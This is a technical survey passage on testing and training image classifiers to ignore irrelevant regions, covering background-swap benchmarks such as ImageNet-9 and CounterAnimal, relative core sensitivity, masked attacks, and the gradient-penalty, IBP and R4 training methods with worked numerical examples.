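Step 4 matters because a region can be irrelevant to one class and essential to another. For example, water is irrelevant to identifying an otter but essential to identifying a lakeshore. A mask that hides the heart removes the main evidence for an enlarged heart, even if it would suit another condition. The gain from individual weights in HICAT also suggests that images within a class can need different treatment.

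Masks that differ between classes can reveal the label, however. Sourget and colleagues showed this with eye photographs by enlarging the masks for only one of the two classes. The AUC of a network given only the optic disc rose to 1.0 with even the smallest enlargement, although the size of the disc is not a sign of glaucoma. Masks set by class should therefore define which changes to penalise or test, not black out parts of the input.

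A region whose relevance is undecided needs its own value in the mask, because a mask with only 0 and 1 forces a choice between relevant and irrelevant. Training can leave the region out of any penalty for using irrelevant features, and a certificate can allow only small changes there. Tests can report one result with the region counted as relevant and another with it counted as irrelevant. If a classifier passes only one of these tests, its robustness depends on whether the region is relevant.

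## Measuring reliance on irrelevant regions

Once a mask marks a region as irrelevant, one can test whether a trained classifier still uses it by changing only that region and counting how often the prediction changes. How much this test reveals depends on the change, since even a classifier that uses only the background can give the same predictions when the change is mild.

### Five ways to change the region

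The earlier classifier is a useful test case. It labels a picture "bird" when the top strip averages more than 0.5. The strip averages 0.8 in bird pictures and 0.2 in bear pictures.

Noise is the mildest change. If the strip has 1,000 pixels, adding independent random noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 to each one typically moves their average by about 0.008, because the noise largely cancels out. None of the classifier's answers change, even though it uses only the strip.

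Replacement swaps an image's background for one from another photograph. When a bird is placed against the forest from a bear photograph, the image's strip averages 0.2 and the classifier's answer changes to "bear".

Removal fills the region with a single colour. If the fill is black, this classifier calls every animal a bear, so the bear pictures pass and the bird pictures fail. A classifier can also pass the removal test and fail the replacement test, even though removal takes away more evidence. Suppose another classifier adds 1 for a bird's body or subtracts 1 for a bear's, then adds 2 for sky or subtracts 2 for forest. It answers "bird" when the total is positive and "bear" when it is negative. On a blank background, only the body affects the total, so the classifier is always right. With a bird in front of a forest, the total is $-1$ and the answer is "bear".

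An attack confined to the mask searches for the most damaging pixel values, so it is a stronger test than replacement. The two-digit network still worked with random digits in the irrelevant half, but usually failed when PGD optimized the pixels there.

A certified bound over all pixel values in the mask also covers every other change in this list, as long as the noise keeps those values between 0 and 1. Proving such a bound takes a long time even for networks that classify digits and traffic signs, so an attack is usually the strongest practical test for large photographs.

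| Change to the region | What a pass shows | What may still be true |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | The answer does not need the region's fine detail | The classifier uses the region's overall brightness, colour or large shapes |
| Another background | The answer withstands the backgrounds tried | A different background changes the answer |
| Removal | The other pixels are enough when the region has this fill | The classifier follows the region when it contradicts the object |
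| Attack within the mask | The attacks used did not find a damaging pattern | A stronger attack finds one |
| Certified bound | No values in the region change the answer for this image | The answer or the mask is wrong |

### Relative core sensitivity

The effect of noise in one region is hard to interpret alone, because some networks cope with noise better than others regardless of where it is. Singla and colleagues therefore compare two accuracies on the Salient ImageNet test images. Core accuracy, $acc^{(C)}$, is measured with noise outside the relevant region, and spurious accuracy, $acc^{(S)}$, with noise on it. A network that relies on relevant features should have a high core accuracy and a low spurious accuracy.

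They combine the two in a measure called relative core sensitivity (RCS):

$$\mathrm{RCS}=\frac{acc^{(C)}-acc^{(S)}}{2\min(\bar a,\,1-\bar a)},\qquad \bar a=\frac{acc^{(C)}+acc^{(S)}}{2}.$$

The denominator is the largest possible gap between two accuracies whose average is $\bar a$. The gap is largest when the lower accuracy is 0 if $\bar a$ is below a half, and when the higher accuracy is 1 if $\bar a$ is above a half.

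Suppose a network scores 0.80 with noise in the spurious region and 0.50 with noise in the core region. The average is 0.65, and the largest possible gap with that average is 0.70 (between 1.00 and 0.30). The actual gap is 0.30, so the RCS is $0.30/0.70\approx0.43$. A network that resists noise better might score 0.95 and 0.85. Its gap is smaller, at 0.10, but the largest possible gap with its average of 0.90 is 0.20, so its RCS is higher, at 0.50.

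A network that has learned almost nothing can also have the same RCS as a much more accurate one. Accuracies of 2% with noise in the spurious region and 0.8% with noise in the core region give $1.2/2.8\approx0.43$, the same RCS as 80% and 50%. The networks differ in their absolute sensitivities, which are the drops from the accuracy on unaltered images. If the better network scores 85% on unaltered images, its accuracy drops by 5 points with noise in the spurious region and 35 with noise in the core region. If the poor one scores 2.1%, the drops are only 0.1 and 1.3 points, because it has learned little that noise could destroy. A report of RCS should therefore include the accuracy on unaltered images and both drops.

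Before using the masks, Singla and colleagues widened each core mask by 30 pixels, because the core masks often missed part of the object. They also replaced each spurious mask with everything outside the widened core mask, because the spurious masks often covered part of the object. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.25.

Among the 42 networks tested, the average RCS was 0.41 for convolutional networks and 0.23 for transformers, which let all patches of the image exchange information. The lowest values came from transformer versions of CLIP, a vision-language model that, like SigLIP2, picks the text label closest to the picture. Ordinary accuracy does not predict core accuracy, since two networks only 0.37 points apart on unaltered images differed by 9.23 points in core accuracy. But all these figures come from tests that use noise, which can leave a background's overall colour and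 layout intact.

### ImageNet-9

ImageNet-9 tests how classifiers respond when the whole background changes. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, grouped ImageNet categories into nine broad ones, such as dog, insect and vehicle, with 450 test images each. They cut out the objects with a program called GrabCut and made several versions of every image. One version shows the object on black. Others show it on a background from the same broad category, a random category, or the next category in a fixed order. To show the background alone, they covered the object's bounding box with repeated strips of the surrounding scene.

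The table gives the percentage accuracy of two ResNet-50 networks, one trained on all of ImageNet and the other only on images from the nine categories.

| Test images | Trained on ImageNet | Trained on nine categories |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.2 | 96.3 |
| Background only | 17.8 | 43.6 |
| Object on a background from its own category | 82.3 | 89.9 |
| Object on a background from a random category | 76.3 | 75.6 |
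| Difference between the last two | 6.0 | 14.3 |

Guessing gives 11%. The background gap is the main measure because both versions contain a cut-out object on a new background and differ only in the link between background and category. The ImageNet network's accuracy drops 19.9 points from the original images to those with random backgrounds. But 13.9 points of that drop already appear when the new background comes from the right category, so rough edges and other side effects of the editing may cause much of the drop.

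Xiao and colleagues could not explain why the ImageNet network relies less on backgrounds. Training on finer categories reduced the gap by only 2.3 points, and training on more images made no noticeable difference.

Random backgrounds also understate the worst case. Xiao and colleagues searched the available backgrounds for the most harmful ones and found that, for 87.5% of the objects, at least one background made the classifier name the background's category instead of the object's. A single insect background did this to as many as 52% of the non-insect objects. All of these backgrounds came from real photographs, with no pattern tailored to the network.

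Later papers have refined how researchers use the dataset. An ordinary ImageNet classifier has 1,000 categories, so *Decomposition of Evidence, Contradiction, and Fragility in Perturbation Responses* (2026) adds up its probabilities within each of the dataset's nine groups. Confusing two breeds of dog then doesn't count as an error, so the test doesn't detect when a background changes the answer only within a group. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) compares images with the same object in the same position, then repeats the comparison with the object on a neutral background. If the results agree, they probably don't depend on which background the object was given.

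### Backgrounds at increasing distance

ImageNet-9 treats a background as either matching or not. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, measured how unrelated it is. In the last layer of an ImageNet classifier, each category $i$ has a list of weights $u_i$, and categories that look alike tend to have similar lists. The distance between two categories is

$$D_{ij}=1-\frac{u_i\cdot u_j}{\|u_i\|\,\|u_j\|},$$

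which they rescaled and averaged over ten networks. They then pasted objects from 918 categories onto 1,137 backgrounds whose original objects they had removed, and tested 35 networks, including CLIP.

Accuracy fell steadily as the distance grew, by 9 to 19 points between the closest and the most distant pairs. The decline remained in every network after controlling for the object's size and position. Distances based on the meanings of the category names gave differently shaped curves, however, so the result depends on how distance is measured. Accuracy rose with distance for a minority of backgrounds, more often scenes with human activity or buildings than natural scenes.

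Accuracy was 12 to 16 percentage points lower than on the original photographs when the object was shown alone on black, white or random noise, and the choice of fill made little difference. When shown only the background, six representative networks named the missing object correctly 13.3% of the time on average, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among 1,000 categories. About a quarter of their wrong answers were among the 25 categories closest to the right one, so the background also helps narrow down the category when the network gets it wrong.

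### CounterAnimal and vision-language models

A network may fail on pasted objects because they look artificial. The CounterAnimal dataset avoids this problem by using unedited photographs of 45 kinds of animal. In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) divided the photographs of each kind by background into a common group and a counter group, such as polar bears on snow and polar bears on grass. One version of CLIP recognised 97.62% of the bears on snow and 70.91% of those on grass. CLIP had looked robust on earlier test sets, but their makers had usually chosen images to expose the weaknesses of networks trained on ImageNet.

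CounterAnimal has the reverse bias. As Agarwal and colleagues point out, the division into groups depends on CLIP's accuracy, so part of the gap in its accuracy between the groups comes from the selection. The groups also differ in more than background. Flamingos, for example, stand in different poses.

Agarwal and colleagues tried to measure how much of the gap the background explains. They made heatmaps of CLIP's wrong answers by blocking groups of image patches, then checked whether the highlighted area lay on the animal or the background. CLIP misclassified 32.1% of the common group and 46.6% of the counter group, but they attributed only 6.23% and 7.26% of these errors to the background. Those errors make up about 2.0% of the images in the common group and 3.4% in the counter group, so they would account for only 1.4 points of the 14.5-point gap. Most of the errors were confusions between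 similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

*Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) describes OCCAM, a method that isolates the object before classifying it. In tests of two large CLIP models, the gap between the groups stayed at about 10% for one model and 6% for the other, with or without OCCAM. If the gap were entirely due to the background, isolating the animal should have reduced it, so the result suggests that something else contributes.

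The small share of errors attributed to the background is still doubtful, because a heatmap centred on the animal does not rule out an influence from the background. Jaguars and cheetahs look similar, so the grass may be what leads the classifier to label the jaguar a cheetah. Changing the background of the same photograph would test this more directly.

Agarwal and colleagues built a dataset called COVAR by taking 50 photographs from each of 33 ImageNet categories and using an image-editing model to place each object in 20 settings, such as a beach or a kitchen. CLIP's accuracy fell by 23.78 points on average, with almost no loss in a few categories and a loss of more than 50 points in others. The editing model may have altered some of the objects, so the average probably overstates the effect of the backgrounds. It still suggests that CLIP depends on them considerably more than the heatmaps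 imply.

*From What to How* (2025) tests whether models score a category higher for real examples of it than for images that contain only a feature associated with it. Larger CLIP models separated these two kinds of image better than smaller ones, and CLIP did better than ordinary linear classifiers. The way a model learns from captions may also matter. In *LeVLJEPA*, Kuhn, Serra and colleagues (2026) trained three vision-language models with the same design and data. The model that learned to predict the caption's representation from the image's, and vice versa, was more robust to background changes than the two that learned to tell matching captions from mismatched ones, as CLIP and SigLIP do.

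Less is known about models that give free-text answers to questions about images. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) argues that evaluations of these models often report an overall rate of errors or invented objects, without separating answers based on the object from answers based on its usual surroundings.

### Planted shortcuts

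Nobody knows exactly which shortcuts exist in natural photographs, but a decoy dataset contains one that the experimenter has planted. For example, the experimenter can add a grey square to the corner of each image of a handwritten digit. The square's shade indicates the digit in the training images but is random in the test images. Jacobsen and colleagues planted a shortcut in the same way, by adding a single pixel that indicates the digit.

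A decoy test needs a control, because the network would make some errors even without the shortcut. Achara, Yahathugoda and colleagues (2026), in *Right Regions, Wrong Labels*, provide one in a study of segmentation, where a network outlines the object and names it. They pasted land birds and water birds onto land and water scenes. Bird and scene matched in 95% of the images in one training set and in half the images in a control set of the same size. The test images contained all four combinations equally often.

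With the control set, a ResNet-50-based network labeled 5.7% of the bird pixels as the wrong kind of bird and mistook 2.6% for background. With the planted correlation, these figures rose to 12.6% and 4.0%. The correlation therefore increased wrong-bird labels by 6.9 percentage points, but bird pixels mistaken for background by only 1.4. This is direct evidence that a background can change the label even when the network correctly locates the object, a kind of error that Agarwal and colleagues' heatmaps could miss.

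*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) makes a decoy test from the unedited CounterAnimal photographs. For example, every training image of a ptarmigan might show snow, and every training image of a prairie chicken, a similar bird, might show grass. The test images reverse the pairing. Accuracy on these images serves as worst-group accuracy, and averaging it with accuracy on the usual pairings would hide a failure.

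Passing a decoy test shows only that a network did not rely on the planted shortcut in that training set. A model that is already trained needs a different test, because its training data contains no planted shortcut. A planted shortcut may be easier or harder to learn than a natural one, so results for grey squares may not carry over to backgrounds such as forests and skies.

### Grey fills, outlines and leaking masks

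Removing the background seems to leave only the object, but the fill is a background too. Meivar and Avidan (2026), in *Object-Only Is Not Context-Free*, examined its effect in object retrieval. Given an object in one photograph, a program looks for the most similar object in a database of about 845,000, and succeeds if the two belong to the same category. A network describes each object by the average of its internal features over the object's outline. They ran the test in steps:

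1. Fill everything outside the object's outline with grey, and search the database.
2. Widen the visible area around the object by 5, 10, 15, 30 and then 50 pixels, and search again each time.
3. Show the full photograph and search once more.

At every step they averaged the features over the original outline, so only the visible surroundings of the object changed. The database always held objects from full photographs. The table shows the percentage of top matches that were correct for six of the ten networks.

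| Network | Object only | Full photograph | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-G (trained without labels) | 59.3 | 88.2 | 67 |
| ConvNeXt-L (trained with labels) | 45.0 | 68.2 | 66 |
| MAE (trained to fill in hidden patches) | 13.7 | 24.1 | 57 |
| SigLIP2-512 (vision-language) | 47.1 | 85.8 | 55 |
| EVA-02-CLIP (vision-language) | 37.0 | 76.7 | 48 |
| EVA-02-MIM (trained to fill in hidden patches) | 18.5 | 66.3 | 28 |

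MAE retains a larger share than SigLIP2 only because its accuracy on full photographs is so low. Meivar and Avidan recommend reading the share together with absolute accuracy, for the same reason as with RCS.

Accuracy recovered gradually as the visible area grew, and a 5-pixel ring hardly helped. In one example, DINOv2-G gave a wrong match for a doughnut on a grey background, then matched it to a cake, and matched it to another doughnut only when more of the scene was visible. Accuracy fell most for small objects. On average, the networks retained 20% of their accuracy for the smallest third of objects and 80% for the largest third.

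The wrong matches show that the networks treated the grey as part of the scene. When a search failed on grey, the object's description had become more similar to those of objects on plain backgrounds than to those of objects on cluttered ones. The most common wrong category was "kite", because photographs of kites mostly show empty sky. Although only features inside the object's outline were averaged, the networks had already mixed information from the surroundings into them.

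A different fill does not solve the problem. Black gave almost the same ranking of networks as grey. A blurred copy of the background raised the share that two networks retained by 9 to 12 points, but the gain disappeared when Meivar and Avidan shuffled the background pixels, which kept the colours but destroyed the layout. The blur had evidently preserved some of the scene. When they pasted objects into random real scenes instead of using an artificial fill, accuracy fell for all ten networks, and for eight it fell at least as much as with grey. So although the grey affects which wrong match a network picks, it is not the main reason for the loss.

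The test measures how much the networks depend on the surroundings, but not whether this dependence is a mistake. Some of the accuracy is lost because masking removes real evidence, particularly for small objects. The test is also harsher than most classification tests because it compares masked objects with a database of unmasked ones.

Cutting along an outline adds information to the image. A "background-only" image with an object-shaped hole still shows the object's shape. A rectangular box hides the shape but reveals the size. Xiao and colleagues trained a network only on objects against black, so that it could learn nothing about scenes. It still classified about 23% of the background-only images correctly, compared with 11% for guessing, apparently by using the size of the box. When the background is removed instead, softening the edges of the cut-outs is a simple way to check whether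 the cut itself affects the result. In Meivar and Avidan's test, softening raised the share retained by only 1.2 points.

Masks can also leak by leaving part of the original region visible. Xiao and colleagues removed test images by hand when the cut-out kept much of its old background. They also avoided filling the hole with a generative model, because the model might learn to complete a damaged flower by adding an insect, which would restore the object that the experimenter had removed. Bersch and colleagues did use a generative model, under human supervision, so a little of their 13.3% may come from this kind of leak.

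### When to believe a masked attack

An attack confined to the mask avoids the choice of fill, because it can try any of them. Its weakness is that a poor search looks the same as a robust classifier. Several precautions make a pass more credible:

1. **Take enough steps to cross the permitted range.** If each step moves a pixel by at most $\alpha$ and the pixel may have to travel a distance $r$, the attack needs at least $r/\alpha$ steps. For the attack in the two-digit test, that is about 64 steps, and it took only ten. Gradients change direction along the way, so a credible attack takes several times the minimum and starts from several random points.
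2. **Use several attack methods, and combine them image by image.** An image counts as a pass only if it survives all of them. If 60 of 100 images survive one attack and 55 survive another, but only 40 survive both, the accuracy to report is 40%. At least one method should work without gradients, because a saturated network can have a gradient of zero and still change its answer after a large change.
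3. **Plot accuracy against the permitted change.** If accuracy rises as the limit grows, as it did in Miklautz and colleagues' animal photographs, the search is failing. Reusing every successful image from the smaller limit removes the rise from the plot, but the attack itself still needs repair.
4. **Try ordinary backgrounds and blank fills as well.** With no limit on the change, these are all permitted, so an attack should do at least as much damage as the worst of them. On the ImageNet-9 objects, for example, an unlimited attack that left much more than 12.5% accuracy would be weaker than a search through existing photographs.
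5. **Look at the successful images.** The pixels outside the mask should be identical to the original. If the attack has drawn a second animal in the background, the new answer may be correct, depending on the task.

An attack gives an upper limit on worst-case accuracy, because a stronger attack might cause more errors. A certified bound gives a lower limit, because a verifier may fail to prove that an answer is robust even when it is. If attacks leave 62% of the answers correct and a verifier can guarantee 48%, worst-case accuracy is between 48% and 62%. A wide interval means that the attack is too weak, the verifier's bounds are too loose, or both.

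## Training with annotated irrelevant regions

When a test shows that a classifier depends on an irrelevant region, masks like those used in the test can help retrain it. The training methods below take a mask for each training image and add a term to the loss that grows with the network's dependence on the masked pixels. Once trained, the network needs no masks. These methods all assume that the masks are correct, so if a mask covers real evidence, the network learns to ignore that evidence.

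### Penalising the gradient

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez proposed the simplest such term in *Right for the Right Reasons* (2017). It penalises the input gradient inside the mask. In the form that Heo and colleagues use, training minimises

$$\sum_n L(\theta,x_n,y_n)+\lambda\sum_n\big\|m_n\odot\nabla_x f(x_n)\big\|_2^2+\tfrac{\beta}{2}\|\theta\|_2^2.$$

The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the gradient penalty. The last term is weight decay, which penalises large parameters and so makes the network's output vary more smoothly with its input.

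The horse classifier from earlier, with the score $0.5h+2w-1$, has a gradient of 2 with respect to the watermark $w$. If the mask covers the watermark, the penalty is $4\lambda$. The sound classifier, with the score $2h-1$, has no penalty. Both recognise a clearly visible horse with a watermark, so the ordinary loss does little to favour the sound one, but the penalty favours it. The penalty leaves out gradients on the relevant pixels because nobody knows in advance how large they should be.

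Later methods kept this structure but replaced the gradient with other measures of influence, because gradients don't always accurately show which features a network uses. One of them, CDEP, estimates how much the masked features together contribute to the output.

### Why a zero gradient is not enough

The penalty depends only on the slope at the training images. Suppose that the watermark is either absent ($w=0$) or fully visible ($w=1$) in every training photograph, and that the network's score includes the term

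$$g(w)=3w^2-2w^3.$$

The slope of this term is $6w(1-w)$, which is 0 at $w=0$ and $w=1$, so the penalty is 0 on the training images. Adding a watermark still raises the score by 1, because the term rises between those two values.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models*, derive a bound that shows what the penalty leaves out. If the background changes by a distance $d$ and the object stays the same, the output changes by at most

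$$\big\|\nabla_{\text{background}}f(x)\big\|\,d+\frac{c}{2}\,d^2,$$

where $c$ limits how fast the gradient itself can change. The gradient penalty reduces only the first part. In the watermark example, the first part is 0, $d$ is 1 and $c$ is 6, so the bound still allows a change of 3.

Weight decay reduces the second part, because the function computed by a network with small parameters cannot bend sharply between training images. Heo and colleagues illustrate this with a three-layer network that should ignore the vertical coordinate of two-dimensional data. Without weight decay, the boundary between the classes was vertical near each training point but curved in between, and strong weight decay made it nearly straight. They also prove a related result for Gaussian processes, a type of model whose smoothness is set explicitly.

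However, weight decay smooths the network's response to every feature, including the relevant ones. Heo and colleagues found that, on photographs of leaves, a network trained with the gradient penalty responded to only a small part of the leaf. They attribute this to too much smoothing.

### Changing the masked pixels during training

A more direct approach is to change the masked pixels and train the network to give the correct answer anyway. Heo and colleagues minimise

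$$\sum_n\Big[L(\theta,x_n,y_n)+\alpha\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\kappa}L(\theta,x_n+\delta\odot m_n,y_n)\Big],$$

where $\alpha$ is the weight of the worst-case loss and $\kappa$ limits the change to each masked pixel. In the watermark example, a large enough $\kappa$ lets training remove the watermark completely. The network then has to recognise the horse without it, so the flat slope at $w=1$ no longer hides the problem.

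Nobody can compute the maximum exactly for a large network, so Heo and colleagues compare three approximations. The one that needs the least compute adds random noise to the masked pixels and averages the loss over several noisy copies. Another uses a PGD attack to search for a harmful change, which takes several extra passes through the network for each image and may still miss the worst change.

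Interval bound propagation (IBP) computes an upper bound on the maximum loss without any search. It is fast, but its bounds become loose in deep networks. Heo and colleagues recommend it only for networks with fewer than four layers, although their experiments on leaves and skin lesions used four convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones.

### Interval bound propagation on one layer

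IBP replaces each input value with a range and works out the range of every unit, layer by layer. Suppose that each input $x_i$ can be anything within $r_i$ of its central value $c_i$. A weighted sum with weights $w_i$ and constant $b$ then lies in the range

$$\sum_i w_ic_i+b\;\pm\;\sum_i|w_i|\,r_i.$$

If the unit is a ReLU, which replaces negative values with 0, the program applies the same rule to both ends of the range.

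Take a relevant input $a=0.8$, which stays fixed, and an irrelevant input $u=0.5$, which can change by up to $\kappa=0.5$ and so take any value from 0 to 1. A single layer computes one score for "bird" and one for "bear":

| Score | Central value | Range before ReLU | Range after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird: $\mathrm{ReLU}(2a-u)$ | 1.10 | 0.60 to 1.60 | 0.60 to 1.60 |
| Bear: $\mathrm{ReLU}(1-1.5u)$ | 0.25 | −0.50 to 1.00 | 0 to 1.00 |

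If the correct answer is "bird", IBP training combines the lowest bird score, 0.60, with the highest bear score, 1.00, and the loss treats this as a mistake. But no value of $u$ produces both scores. The bird score is 0.60 only when $u=1$, where the bear score is 0, and the bear score is 1.00 only when $u=0$, where the bird score is 1.60. The bird score is always at least 0.60 higher than the bear score.

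IBP is pessimistic here because it bounds each score separately, even though both depend on the same $u$. In a deep network, this happens at every layer. Training can still lower the loss by shrinking the weights on $u$ toward zero. If both weights shrink to $-0.25$, the bird score lies between 1.35 and 1.60 and the bear score between 0.75 and 1.00. These ranges don't overlap, so the answer is provably "bird" for every allowed value of $u$.

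### Why large regions are harder

Training on changed pixels becomes less effective as the irrelevant region grows. Heo and colleagues show this for a linear model that predicts a number $y$. In the training data, each of $D$ irrelevant features equals $y$ exactly, and a single relevant feature equals $y$ plus noise with variance $1/K$. Training adds random noise with variance 1 to each irrelevant feature.

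The best linear model weights each feature by its reliability, which is 1 divided by the variance of its noise. The relevant feature counts $K$ times as much as each irrelevant one, so its weight is

$$\frac{K}{K+D}.$$

With $K=10$, this weight is 0.5 for 10 irrelevant features and 0.1 for 90. The average of 90 noisy copies has a variance of 1/90, so it predicts $y$ better than the relevant feature.

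The formula doesn't apply to attacks. An attacker who moves all $D$ features by $\kappa$ in the same direction changes the output by $\kappa$ times their total weight, however many features share that weight. This attack is easy to find in a linear model, but in a neural network PGD has to search for a harmful combination among many more pixels, and if it misses one, the network can still use the region. IBP covers every combination, but its ranges widen as more inputs vary, which makes its loss harder to reduce.

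Heo and colleagues compared training methods on a set of decoy digits. Half of each image shows a handwritten digit and the other half shows a coloured decoy, with the halves swapping places at random. The decoy's colour reveals the label in the training images but goes with a different digit in the test images. Worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the digit that the network recognises least well, was 10.5% with ordinary training, 19.5% with random noise, 46.2% with the gradient penalty, 47.6% with IBP and 51.4% with attacks. Adding the gradient penalty raised it to 95.0% for IBP and 95.8% for attacks.

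To explain the gain, Heo and colleagues compared the size of the gradient inside and outside the mask. The gradient penalty alone reduced the typical gradient on the decoy to 0.0023, but this was still 26% of the gradient on the digit, so the penalty had weakened the network's response to both. With IBP alone, the gradient on the decoy was 6.7, only 5% of the gradient on the digit, so the network responded strongly to the digit but still used the decoy somewhat. Combining the methods gave a low gradient on the decoy both in absolute terms and relative to the digit.

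### Results on leaves and skin lesions

Heo and colleagues also used two sets of real images with known shortcuts. In photographs of healthy and diseased leaves, standard networks had relied on the nutrient solution in the background. The masks cover the background, and an average colour replaces it in the test images. In the skin-lesion images, about half of the harmless lesions have a coloured patch beside them, but none of the cancerous ones do. The masks cover the patches. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, averaged over three training runs.

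| Training | Leaves | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 54.8 | 55.9 |
| Gradient penalty | 68.2 | 60.2 |
| Random noise | 64.5 | 55.2 |
| Attacks | 78.5 | 64.4 |
| IBP | 73.8 | 64.2 |
| Attacks and gradient penalty | 76.7 | 67.5 |
| IBP and gradient penalty | 80.1 | 65.2 |

Attacks and IBP did clearly better than the gradient penalty. Heo and colleagues write that combined methods beat their separate parts on every dataset, but their table shows that adding the gradient penalty to attacks lowered accuracy on the leaves from 78.5% to 76.7%. The leaf test only removes the background, so it does not show whether a network would classify by a background that contradicts the leaf.

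They also trained a ResNet-18 on about 600 Salient ImageNet photographs in six categories. Relative core sensitivity, multiplied by 100, was 47.9 with ordinary training, 52.5 with the gradient penalty, 58.7 with attacks and 65.0 with both. Accuracy on unaltered images fell from 96.4% to 88.3% with the gradient penalty alone, but only to 94.6% with both.

#### The cost to cancer detection

Worst-group accuracy does not show a serious drawback in the skin-lesion results. The next table gives Heo and colleagues' accuracy for each group without a patch, with the average of the two in the last column.

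| Training | Harmless, no patch | Cancerous | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55.9 | 79.6 | 67.8 |
| Gradient penalty | 67.1 | 63.2 | 65.2 |
| Attacks | 65.4 | 71.7 | 68.6 |
| IBP | 68.4 | 67.7 | 68.1 |
| Attacks and gradient penalty | 69.6 | 70.4 | 70.0 |
| IBP and gradient penalty | 66.6 | 68.9 | 67.8 |

Every method in the table missed more cancers than ordinary training did. The combination with the best worst-group accuracy, attacks plus the gradient penalty, missed about 30 of every 100 cancers, compared with 20 for ordinary training.

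The average hardly changed, so much of the improvement in worst-group accuracy may come from a shift in the balance between the two kinds of error. The ordinary network called many lesions without a patch cancerous, which caught more cancers but also raised more false alarms. A network that just answered "harmless" more often would produce a similar change. An AUC for the images without patches would show whether the network had become better at distinguishing cancerous from harmless lesions, because AUC does not depend on the decision threshold. Anyone using these methods for diagnosis should set a minimum accuracy on cancers before choosing a model.

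### Penalising the gradient throughout the region

Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, return to the gradient but penalise its largest value over a range of changes to the masked pixels. Their method, R4 (short for "robustly right for the right reasons"), minimises

$$L(\theta,x,y)+\lambda\max_{\|\xi\|\le\epsilon}\big\|m\odot\nabla_x f(x+m\odot\xi)\big\|_2.$$

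In the watermark example, the slope is 0 at $w=1$, so the original penalty doesn't detect the classifier's reliance on the watermark. If $\epsilon=0.1$, R4 can also check the slope at $w=0.9$, where it is 0.54. An attack with the same limit would barely reveal the reliance, because moving $w$ from 1 to 0.9 lowers the score by only 0.028. An attack that can remove the whole watermark would reveal it, but searching such a large range is harder in a real image.

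If the length of the masked gradient never exceeds $g$ within the range, changing the masked pixels by a distance $d$ changes the output by at most $gd$. The penalty does not limit the gradient on the relevant pixels, so R4 should need less weight decay than the original method.

#### Sampled, attacked and certified forms

Like the worst-case loss, the largest gradient is too hard to compute exactly, so R4 has three forms. Rand-R4 samples random changes inside the mask and keeps the worst result. Adv-R4 uses PGD to change the gradient instead of the answer. These two forms can underestimate the largest gradient.

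Cert-R4 extends IBP to the gradient and gives an upper limit. In the one-layer example, the bird unit is positive for every allowed $u$, so its slope with respect to $u$ is $-1$. The bear unit's slope may be $-1.5$ if the unit is active or 0 if it is inactive. The slope of the bird score minus the bear score therefore lies between $-1$ and $0.5$. Each of these calculations takes at most about four times as much computation as an ordinary forward and backward pass through the network.

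The paper's objective penalises the size of the gradient, but its formulas for these three forms measure how far the gradient moves from its value at the training image. If a network's score contains the term $3w$, that term's slope is 3 everywhere, so a penalty on change alone would be 0. An implementation therefore needs to penalise the size as well.

#### Results for R4

Ghitu and colleagues used the same two sets of real images. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation across training runs.

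| Training | Leaves | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 52.53 ± 10.0 | 51.66 ± 3.1 |
| Gradient penalty | 64.80 ± 20.6 | 63.00 ± 4.1 |
| IBP and gradient penalty | 75.97 ± 5.1 | 70.91 ± 2.1 |
| Rand-R4 | 66.45 ± 29.2 | 78.15 ± 4.5 |
| Adv-R4 | 79.20 ± 5.7 | 66.65 ± 1.9 |
| Cert-R4 | 82.25 ± 1.1 | 71.52 ± 9.2 |

On leaves, Cert-R4 was the most accurate and varied least between runs. On skin lesions, it beat the older combination by only 0.6 points, far less than the variation between runs. Rand-R4 did best on the lesions but was very unreliable on the leaves, so no form was clearly best overall.

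On the Salient ImageNet subset, relative core sensitivity (again multiplied by 100) was 48.48 with ordinary training, 51.56 with the gradient penalty, 62.43 with Rand-R4 and 68.51 with Adv-R4. Adv-R4 and ordinary training both had an accuracy of 99.10%. There is no result for Cert-R4 on this larger network.

These scores can't be compared directly with those of Heo and colleagues, because methods tested in both papers gave different results. IBP with the gradient penalty reached 80.1% on leaves and 65.2% on lesions in the earlier paper, compared with 75.97% and 70.91% here. The gap is larger for the decoy digits, where the gradient penalty alone scored 46.2% in the earlier paper and 85.43% in this one. Ghitu and colleagues' decoy was a small grey patch in the corner, which is much easier to suppress than one that fills half the image.

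Their decoy digits do show how the methods differ. Ghitu and colleagues computed how much the gradient could vary when the masked or the relevant pixels changed. For the gradient penalty, the average was 4.35 in the masked region and 7.7 in the relevant one. For Cert-R4, it was 0.93 and 39.4. Cert-R4 thus kept the gradient steady when the masked patch changed, while still letting it vary with the digit.

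### Missing and inaccurate masks

Drawing masks takes a lot of work, so it matters how many a method needs. Ghitu and colleagues kept all the training images but supplied masks for only some of them. On the decoy digits, worst-group accuracy with Cert-R4 stayed about the same until there were no masks. They conclude that R4 can work with masks for 20% of the images. The gradient penalty and IBP got worse quickly as the share of images with masks fell.

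That comparison is hard to interpret because Ghitu and colleagues reduced weight decay in proportion to the share of masks. When they kept weight decay at its original level, the accuracy of the older methods on the decoy digits hardly depended on the number of masks. Much of the decline therefore seems to come from weaker weight decay. On a similar set of skin images with coloured patches, missing masks did more harm, but weight decay still had a large effect.

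Ordinary training in these experiments used no weight decay, so some of the older methods' advantage over it may not come from the masks. A fair test of any method here should include a network trained on labels alone with well-chosen weight decay.

Ghitu and colleagues then gave R4 four kinds of faulty mask:

- Enlarged masks did the most harm, because they cover part of the object and teach the network to ignore it.
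- Slightly shifted masks also lowered accuracy, as they cover some of the object and miss some of the patch.
- Misplaced masks, which miss the patch altogether, did harm too, especially when the masks were large.
- Shrunken masks made little difference.

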